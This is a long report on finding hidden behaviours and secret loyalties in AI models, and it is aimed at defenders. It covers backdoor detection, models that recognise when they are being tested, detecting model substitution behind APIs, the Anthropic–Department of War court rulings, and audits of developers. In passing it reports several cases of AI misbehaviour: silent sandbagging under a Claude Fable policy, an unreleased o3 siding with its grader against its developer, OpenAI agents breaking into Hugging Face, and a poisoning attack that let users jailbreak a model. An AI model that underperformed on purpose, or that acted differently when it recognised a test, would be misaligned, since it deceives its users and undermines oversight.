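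Like a probe, the detector cannot clear a system before use unless the examiner already has the trigger. It would also have trouble detecting the ministry's main worry, since code with a weak login check means almost the same thing as code with a sound one. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't need the trigger. The examiner starts with an ordinary prompt and keeps feeding the model's output back to it, on the theory that a backdoored model will drift towards the malicious text in its training data. Like Microsoft's scanner, this test works only if the poison left a strong enough trace.

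### Models that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's cars passed inspection because their software recognised the official test. A language model could pass a test the same way if it can tell testing from real use, and recent models are fairly good at this.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested did best. Models released since then may well be better.

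Some of this may reflect writing style. The models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other companies' models. Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote the real conversations accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and they corrected for part of this effect.

Even an imperfect ability to tell tests from real use could be enough for an attacker. Suppose that each conversation is scored on how real it looks, that the scores for tests and real use form two bell curves of equal width, and that a hidden behaviour activates only above a score that 1% of tests exceed. With an AUROC of 0.89, the behaviour could activate in about 28% of real conversations, and with an AUROC of 0.76, in about 9%. The ministry would see the behaviour in roughly 1% of tests and might take it for an ordinary mistake.

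However, Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, not how they act on that knowledge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. This is reassuring about ordinary models but less so about sabotage, because an attacker can train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues did this with a test model in 2025. They could make it behave as it would with real users, but only by adjusting its activations, which a customer cannot do.

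In at least one real audit, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to a 2026 Anthropic document that the same paper cites. The ministry could make its own tests harder to recognise by using real requests from its files, including their spelling mistakes and half-finished code. This would also address a simpler trick, in which the vendor recognises the auditor's account and gives it special treatment, even if the model is unaware of the test.

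### Checking whether the model has changed

If the ministry was satisfied with the assistant in March, it may only want to know whether the vendor is still running the same model in June. Checking this is easier than searching for a backdoor, because the ministry can compare the new answers with the old ones.

**Repeated fixed prompts.** The obvious approach is to send the same prompts regularly and watch for different answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose prompts whose answers shift after even very small changes to the model. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the chance of picking a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. When T is close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score,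 so most prompts give the same answer every time. But if two tokens tie for the highest score, each appears about half the time.

At a low temperature, a tie like this is extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. Suppose an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so the model almost never outputs the other one.

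Chauvin and colleagues find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping the inputs whose answers vary. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tested. Later checks use only one token per answer. The method was about as accurate as tests that use token probabilities and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next-best black-box method. They tried it on 131 services from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of the services.

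**Comparing distributions.** The ministry may instead suspect that the vendor answers only some requests with a different model. If the vendor claims to be running a public model, the ministry can run its own copy and ask whether the answers it receives are plausible for that model. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this in three steps:

1. It calculates how surprising each returned answer is to the claimed model, compared with the answers that model would normally give. The result is a score in standard deviations.
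2. It adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This allows for the different settings that honest providers use.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more of them than honest settings would explain.

One audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents, and a few minutes on a single chip. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%, so a customer who tested that service every week would expect three or four false alarms a year. Most of the others had much lower rates.

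The detection rate varied far more. The table gives the results for services that claimed to run the model Qwen3.8-27B with their normal settings but used a different model to answer some of the 200 requests. The researchers simulated this by mixing real answers from the substitute with answers from their own copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
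|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B** | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash** | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider** | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform** | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows cover the same older model on two services. Under fixed settings, the test caught both versions at similar rates, so the developer's default settings seem to have hidden the difference. Older tests, which compare a batch of the service's answers with a batch from a trusted copy, did worse. After the researchers adjusted two of them to tolerate honest settings, neither caught any 10% substitution in the main comparisons with 200 requests.

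**Token probabilities.** Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These reveal much more than the chosen word, since a probability can shift long before the word changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that sending one token and requesting one in return, repeatedly over time, can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. But many services don't return probabilities, and a vendor hiding a switch could stop returning them.

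**Hardware attestation.** All these methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. The provider can recognise known test prompts and send them to the approved model, or send only a random share of requests to the substitute so that fewer of the tested answers come from it. Special hardware could solve this problem by running the model in a protected area of the chip, which signs a statement of the software and weights it has loaded. The customer can then compare that statement with the approved version. The main obstacle is that the provider has to install this hardware and agree to use it.

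Change detection might reveal a backdoor even if the ministry never sends the trigger, because fine-tuning a backdoor into a model usually alters many weights and so can change its other answers. It would miss a backdoor that leaves all other answers exactly as they were, such as the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues, or one that was already there when the ministry took its first measurements. It would also miss a second model that the vendor uses only for selected customers.

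### A change without an explanation

These tests can show that a service has changed, but almost any cause can produce the same result. Chauvin and colleagues list fine-tuning, compression to save money, new system prompts, different chips and requests sent to the wrong server as possible causes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at their peak. In an outside test, this could have looked much like partial substitution. The unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt could have looked like a routine update.

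The size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it is malicious either. An update that improves the assistant's code may change nearly every answer, while a malicious edit may affect only one file heading. If a vendor updates its product every month, a sensitive test will raise an alarm every month, usually over a harmless update.

Detecting a change is still useful because the ministry then knows when to repeat its tests. The ministry could also require the vendor to announce every change in advance. An unannounced change would then breach the contract, whatever its purpose, and give the ministry grounds to demand the vendor's records.

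## The court dispute over whether Anthropic could alter Claude

If a customer cannot find out by testing what its supplier has built into a model, or might build into the next one, it has to decide how far to trust the supplier. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, faced that decision over Claude in 2026, and the dispute went to two federal courts. The litigation produced sworn statements about what a developer can do to a model after delivery. The department had a strong motive to contradict those statements and had its own access to the systems.

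### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. On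 3 March, Hegseth issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one in the federal district court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

### The claims that the government dropped

The government's technical case began with a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

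In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the department was telling the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

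Michael first described a change made after release by someone with access to the running system. That claim was later abandoned. The surviving claim concerns something already in the weights when the model arrives. The court papers use "backdoor" mainly to mean remote access, but a backdoor can also be trained into a model, and it then needs no further contact with the developer.

### Four technical questions

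Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that the company only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor. Once the model is running, they said, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. They added that Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but that Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot change the model's answers.

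The department offered no evidence to the contrary, and Judge Rita Lin treated the point as undisputed. Its failure to do so is fairly strong evidence for the declarations, because the department and its contractors run the systems and could have looked for an outside connection. Finding one would probably have won the department the case. Grok's behaviour could change overnight in May 2025 because xAI ran the service. If the declarations are accurate, Anthropic has no such control over Claude Gov.

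The declarations also state that a deployed model is static and cannot learn or degrade on its own, which answers the worry about drift in the installed version. They add that Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the department tests and approves before using it.

The department decides when to install a new model, so Lin saw no emergency that would excuse acting before Anthropic could respond. But this control only partly answers the worry about future versions. The department can't learn what an update contains just by having the power to refuse it, and if it refused every update, it would be left with an ageing model.

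Before release, Anthropic trains its models to follow what it considers human values and intentions, which can lead them to refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other firms to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. She also described the two disputed restrictions on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

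Customers can see a refusal and complain or switch supplier, but they may not notice an answer that is deliberately worse than it looks. Anthropic had a policy of giving such answers in 2026. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a passage in the system card for Claude Fable and Mythos, which said that the models would recognise requests aimed at developing advanced language models and limit their own effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry in June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these limits visible. Fortune (2026) reports that the company still downgrades some requests, partly to protect its business and partly to keep foreign adversaries from improving their AI.

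The Fable policy was not part of the California record. It could not have justified the designation, because it became known three months later, and it applied to commercial products rather than Claude Gov. Still, it is the best support for the government's remaining fear, because a developer chose to silently weaken some answers for reasons it thought good. But Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a public document, which a saboteur would not do.

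Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Lin noted that the department had produced no evidence that the tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had planted.

The lack of a rebuttal settled the point in court, but it does not settle the technical question, because normal answers in testing cannot rule out a rare trigger. A model with a date trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents* could pass the department's tests and later start to misbehave on an isolated military network without any message from its developer, even if all of Anthropic's statements about access and updates were true. The department could therefore have used published research to make a better argument about testing than the one it made, although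 that argument applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. She read this as a law against covert acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them for months, and she considered this unrelated to the conduct Congress meant to address.

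The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that many suppliers of military software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The only factor specific to Anthropic was "trust". The department said it had lost trust in the company because Anthropic had been hostile in the press and had criticized the department's views on AI. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms.

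She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine. At the February meeting, Hegseth had threatened as an alternative to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion it was meant to support. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

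The department's remaining claim was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned, among other things, that if this were true, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not by itself explain the punishment. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling leaves the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

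### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under this law. According to the National Law Review's summary, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the word "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive.

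The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" a design that would prevent Claude from performing national security functions. An openly announced refusal fits that description as well as a hidden one, and the majority did not find that Anthropic had planted anything secret. Because the fear was about what Anthropic might do, the department did not have to show that Claude had ever failed in an operation.

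At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks are true of every large language model, so they cannot explain why the department should exclude Claude in particular. The majority relied on Claude's trained restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute, which are at least specific to Anthropic.

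Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions that officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News report, quotes her as writing that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mistakenly says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition.

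| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who might pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Broadest conduct covered** | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| **Does the supplier's motive matter?** | Yes | No |
| **Why the department acted** | To punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
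| **Anthropic's chance to respond** | It should have come first | Afterwards was soon enough |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings conflict more over the government's conduct than over Anthropic's. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive on the company's part, but it thought § 4713 did not require one. The two courts disagree about whether Anthropic's public statements led to its exclusion.

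The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply far beyond AI. The National Law Review points out that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying or send routine updates. If so, the government could exclude a supplier for being able to alter its product, without showing that the product contains a switch or that anyone intends to use one.

### The strongest case for each side

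The government's best argument is that an army has to rely partly on its supplier's motives, because it needs to know how a model will behave in rare and extreme situations, and these are the hardest to reproduce in a test. Anthropic had said that it considered some lawful uses of Claude unacceptable. That gives it a reason to train future models against those uses, and no contract term would reveal such training. Michael also declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If he understood them correctly, that requirement would be a serious constraint during a battle.

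Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, frames the issue as one of accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

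Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier planning to corrupt its models in secret would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet, because an open refusal puts the business at risk and invites scrutiny. Anthropic instead stated its limits and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It had passed an 18-month vetting process for Top Secret work, and the record contains no supply chain concern about it from before the dispute. The department's one example of interference in an operation was a question an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. If the department replaced Claude with another company's model, it would still be relying on a black box.

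How much weight the dispute deserves depends on what the department wanted to do about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI supplier in 10,000 would secretly corrupt a military model, and that an open dispute over the model's use makes this five times as likely. The risk would still be only one in 2,000. That might be a reasonable basis for choosing between two equally good products, since the buyer loses little by taking the safer one. It is a very weak reason to publicly name a company as a national security threat and tell military contractors to cut all ties with it. Even the factor of five is generous to the government, since a secret saboteur would gain little from a public argument.

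Outside commentators have mostly focused more on who should set the limits than on sabotage. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called the government's action a "gross abuse" and supported Anthropic's lawsuit, but thought the company's red lines needed refinement. An article in Tech Policy Press described such terms as "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. The article accepts that such restrictions are common and generally legal, but expresses unease about companies using them to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

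### What the courts have left open

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November 2026. Unless the court changes the result, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems under § 4713, even though Lin has set aside the designation under § 3252.

Neither ruling establishes whether Claude Gov contains a hidden behaviour. The department told the California court about an audit of the Anthropic technology it already had, but did not claim to have found tampering. That omission is weaker evidence against a hidden behaviour than the department's silence about remote access is against an outside connection, because an outside connection might show up in network logs but a trained-in trigger would not. The department's tests, as the record describes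 them, examined only the model's answers, not its weights or training data.

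## What audits can show about a developer's plans

An auditor can't tell from a model's weights why anyone chose the training that produced them. To learn what a developer intends, the auditor also has to examine its staff, its records and the versions of the model that customers never see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information.

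Some argue that an accurate audit of one model can still be misleading, because developers run many versions at once. These include research models that only staff use and custom models that run in a customer's own data centre. If a vendor's public chatbot passed an audit, a finance ministry would learn little about the coding assistant that the vendor had built for it.

### The evidence a company holds

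Auditors mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. Prosecutors and courts can compel a company to produce records, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, including through its source code. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. A customer such as the ministry can write access rights into its contract if the vendor wants the business enough to accept them.

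Training data and code histories could show how a hidden behaviour got into a model. Lamerton and Roger call monitoring of the data a primary line of defence. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and date of every web page they collect, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every filter they apply. Such records could settle disputed cases. For example, Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny helped to write, which DeepSeek's records could confirm or refute.

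An auditor with access to all the training data may still miss poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of them. If 250 are enough to plant a backdoor, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attacker could publish 250,000 and expect 250 to get through. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, all 250,000 would make up about 0.0003%. Filters can also fail completely. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked still could not pick out the poisoned examples. A dishonest developer could also withhold the poisoned examples from the auditor. The AI Act requires providers to document where their data came from, but that documentation does not let an auditor inspect the data itself.

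Records of who changed what could link a hidden behaviour to a person. The tamper-proof logs that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would record who approved each release, what tests it went through and how the developer intended the model to behave. The last of these is especially useful because an auditor can compare the stated purpose of a change with its effect. A full history of training would be much harder to keep, since saving the weights, data and settings at every step would take enormous storage. Logs also miss changes made outside the logged system, and if several people share an account, the log may not identify who made a change.

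Records of computing use could reveal a training run that the developer hasn't mentioned. In the more demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would account for the company's computing power and look for undisclosed runs above an agreed size. But a run that adds a backdoor could be much smaller than any practical threshold. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues on a small filtered model took about 34 chip-hours, while a company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. A run a thousand times larger than that attack would use 1.4% of one day's capacity, and staff could label it as routine testing.

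Internal documents and interviews are the most direct evidence of intent. In the Volkswagen emissions case, road tests revealed the problem, but it took emails and accounts of meetings to show that supervisors had intended it. An auditor of an AI company could read its release checklists, minutes and records of safety exceptions, then ask staff in different departments how they make decisions in practice. Outside a court case, interviews usually require the company's consent.

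Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests a further document that records each time the developer changed course during training, what it had noticed and what it did in response. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is mainly worried about models that acquire hidden goals by accident, but anyone planting a goal on purpose would have to invent an innocent entry for this record or leave the change out. People who know that auditors will read their messages can also make the important decisions in conversation, and managers can choose and prepare the staff auditors meet.

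Versions used only in-house might show a behaviour more plainly than the released model. Apollo Research expects that signs of scheming could peak partway through training and no longer be visible by release. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a study of unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, a late version sided with the program that graded it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Someone who plants a loyalty probably wants to know whether it worked, so the company may have a test for it or an early copy in which it was obvious. But an auditor can't ask for a version without knowing that it exists, and the AI Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the market.

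Employees can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires the largest developers to let employees report anonymously through an internal channel. The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. An engineer who noticed a few odd training examples that favoured one supplier might meet neither condition, though other employment laws could protect them. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

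A developer can limit what any witness knows by dividing up the work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this because an insider who sees only one of the data filters can't easily design poisoned data that passes all of them. They acknowledge that dividing the work also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

### Five advantages for defenders

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have a starting point because a loyalty always favours somebody in particular. It also argues that secret loyalties, unlike open ones, need technical solutions. Kwon and colleagues' research agenda therefore calls for building more test models with loyalties and testing existing defences on them. It also covers how attackers could plant loyalties in practice, how developers can protect their own systems, and how to find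 and remove a loyalty from a finished model.

Dave Banerjee, a co-author of *AI Integrity*, makes the fullest case for optimism in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026). He gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful goals that nobody intended. One is that the list of plausible principals is short, so auditors can test for each name. That advantage is real but modest so far, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew the principal's name.

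Defenders can also plant loyalties in their own models by the attacker's method, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because he is saying only that such traces could exist. The AuditBench results are another reason for caution. The auditing agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so defenders would have to guess the attacker's method correctly.

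Banerjee's boldest argument is that a company could catch an attacker by monitoring what its staff write to AI systems. He thinks a sophisticated loyalty will be too hard for one person to build, so attackers will wait until AI systems can do the research and then order one to do it. The order has to be in fairly plain language, which makes it much easier to monitor than the work of a system that may be cleverer than its overseers. This monitoring would miss an attacker who used a system the company does not monitor, or a simpler loyalty that a person could train by hand, like the narrow ones that Lamerton and Roger put into small models.

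If one developer's model has a hidden loyalty, rivals' models probably don't share it, so comparing models from several developers could expose it. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect every developer at once. But the comparison requires rival models of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest.

He also argues that a developer can remove the attacker as well as the loyalty. If a researcher planted the loyalty, the developer can dismiss them and retrain the model with more confidence, though a foreign intelligence service is harder to remove. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, may return in the next training run for the same reasons as before.

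*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that a loyal model may need to recognise its principal, perhaps by a password or facts that only the principal knows. Auditors could pose as the principal and watch for a change in the model's behaviour. According to the essay, however, a competent attacker would train the model to resist the obvious versions of such tests.

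### Approvals, logs and deterrence

Much of the practical defence is ordinary security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve every change to the training data, the filters and the released weights. Suppose 100 employees can approve changes and two of them would help an attacker. If the company picks two approvers at random for each change, the chance of picking those two is 1 in 4,950. The company can also occasionally add known poisoned examples to its own data. If the filters let them through, somebody may have weakened the filters.

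Protected logs help even if nobody reads them at the time, because an attacker may fear a later investigation. Banerjee's stated goal is to deter attackers, since making an attack impossible is unrealistic. The lower the detection rate, the more severe the penalty must be. If investigators catch one attempt in ten, and a caught attacker gains nothing, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain from a successful attack to make an attempt not worth the risk. If they catch half, the penalty only has to exceed that gain.

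The legal penalties are uncertain, at least in the United States. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether it covers an employee who corrupts a model through access the employer provided.

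### When the leadership is the adversary

Most of these defences assume that an honest company is trying to stop a dishonest insider. They become much weaker if the company's leaders are the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can get around monitoring, give a business reason for unusual access, and influence internal reviews. In the example of the 100 approvers, an executive who assigns the reviewers can pick the two who will help, so the odds of 1 in 4,950 no longer apply.

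Deterrence also weakens, because the prize may be enormous. Banerjee's main fear is that a small group will use secretly loyal systems to concentrate power and perhaps stage a coup. If the coup succeeded, nobody could punish the group.

Automation would remove another safeguard. Volkswagen's supervisors depended on engineers and other employees who could object or disclose the scheme. An executive who could give the same work to AI systems would need far fewer accomplices. The best evidence of the plan would then be the executive's instructions to those systems, and the company would hold the only copy unless someone had arranged for a copy to be kept elsewhere.

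Kwon and colleagues recommend strictly limiting access to the training systems, even for executives. They also want customers to get their testing tools from someone other than the developer, since an attacker inside the company could corrupt the monitor along with the model. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that guards a model against misuse. The developer could similarly protect its logs by sending a fingerprint of each day's log to an outside body, so that nobody could later alter an entry unnoticed. This would not stop someone from leaving a change out of the log.

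Even if auditors overcome these obstacles and find that a model favours the company's chief executive, that wouldn't prove that the executive planted the loyalty. There could be an innocent explanation, as there could be for Grok's habit of consulting Musk's views. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* argues that the more prominent the person is in the training data, the less the loyalty incriminates them. A loyalty that seems designed to avoid detection is much more incriminating. The executive's reaction is also evidence, because someone who had nothing to do with the loyalty is more likely to report it and support removing it.

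Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much deception each could withstand:

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | A few weeks; the model's answers and selected documents | Any intentional concealment | Already in use |
| **2. Moderate** | Months; extensive documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
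| **3. High** | Several years; weights, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion or corrupted monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| **4. Very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Unknown methods of evasion, compromised chips | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues estimated these dates in January 2026, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment would begin soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at the second level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. So the audits that Brundage and colleagues consider realistic would probably catch carelessness, but not a leadership that had set out to hide a loyalty.

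The main obstacles are building monitoring that a company can't corrupt and persuading companies to accept it. Money is a lesser obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top levels could cost several million dollars a year. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do, and this would at least discourage secrecy.

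### What current audits look for

Existing audits are shallower and mostly look for other problems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* notes that most outside auditors can only send a model prompts. Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can keep their systems under control. It thinks this could undermine the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

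METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, has gone furthest towards auditing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information about how they use AI internally. METR says it had more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that repeating these company-wide reviews is more promising than assessing a single model on its release. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. The review asked whether AI systems might act against their developers' wishes, but a secretly loyal model could be doing exactly what somebody at the developer wanted.

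The terms of access can also exclude the most relevant evidence. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. Anyone investigating a suspected backdoor would need to start with how training produced the behaviour.

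In another experiment, in the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside protected hardware that hid the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. Hiding the questions would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. But according to MINT Research, the auditors still had to trust Google to some extent, because they could not inspect all of the code and Google's own services helped to certify the hardware. AVERI shared the results only with Google. The questions came from a general safety test and were not designed to find triggers.

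From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. These are compliance audits, so auditors will look for hidden functions only if a company's obligations include preventing or finding them.

Under laws of this kind, the developer may also choose its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, or a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, addressed the quality of auditors by having them enrol with the state and letting people report their misconduct, but it didn't require developers to hire an auditor.

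| Arrangement | Status | Does it look for hidden functions? |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's company reviews** | First completed in early 2026; another tentatively planned for late 2026 | Not for planted ones; it looks for AI systems that defy their developers |
| **AVERI's protected testing** | Pilot completed in summer 2026 | No, although others could put questions about a suspected trigger through the same system |
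| **Apollo Research's training-run assessments** | Proposed; developers do parts of this themselves | It would look for scheming and might come across planted data |
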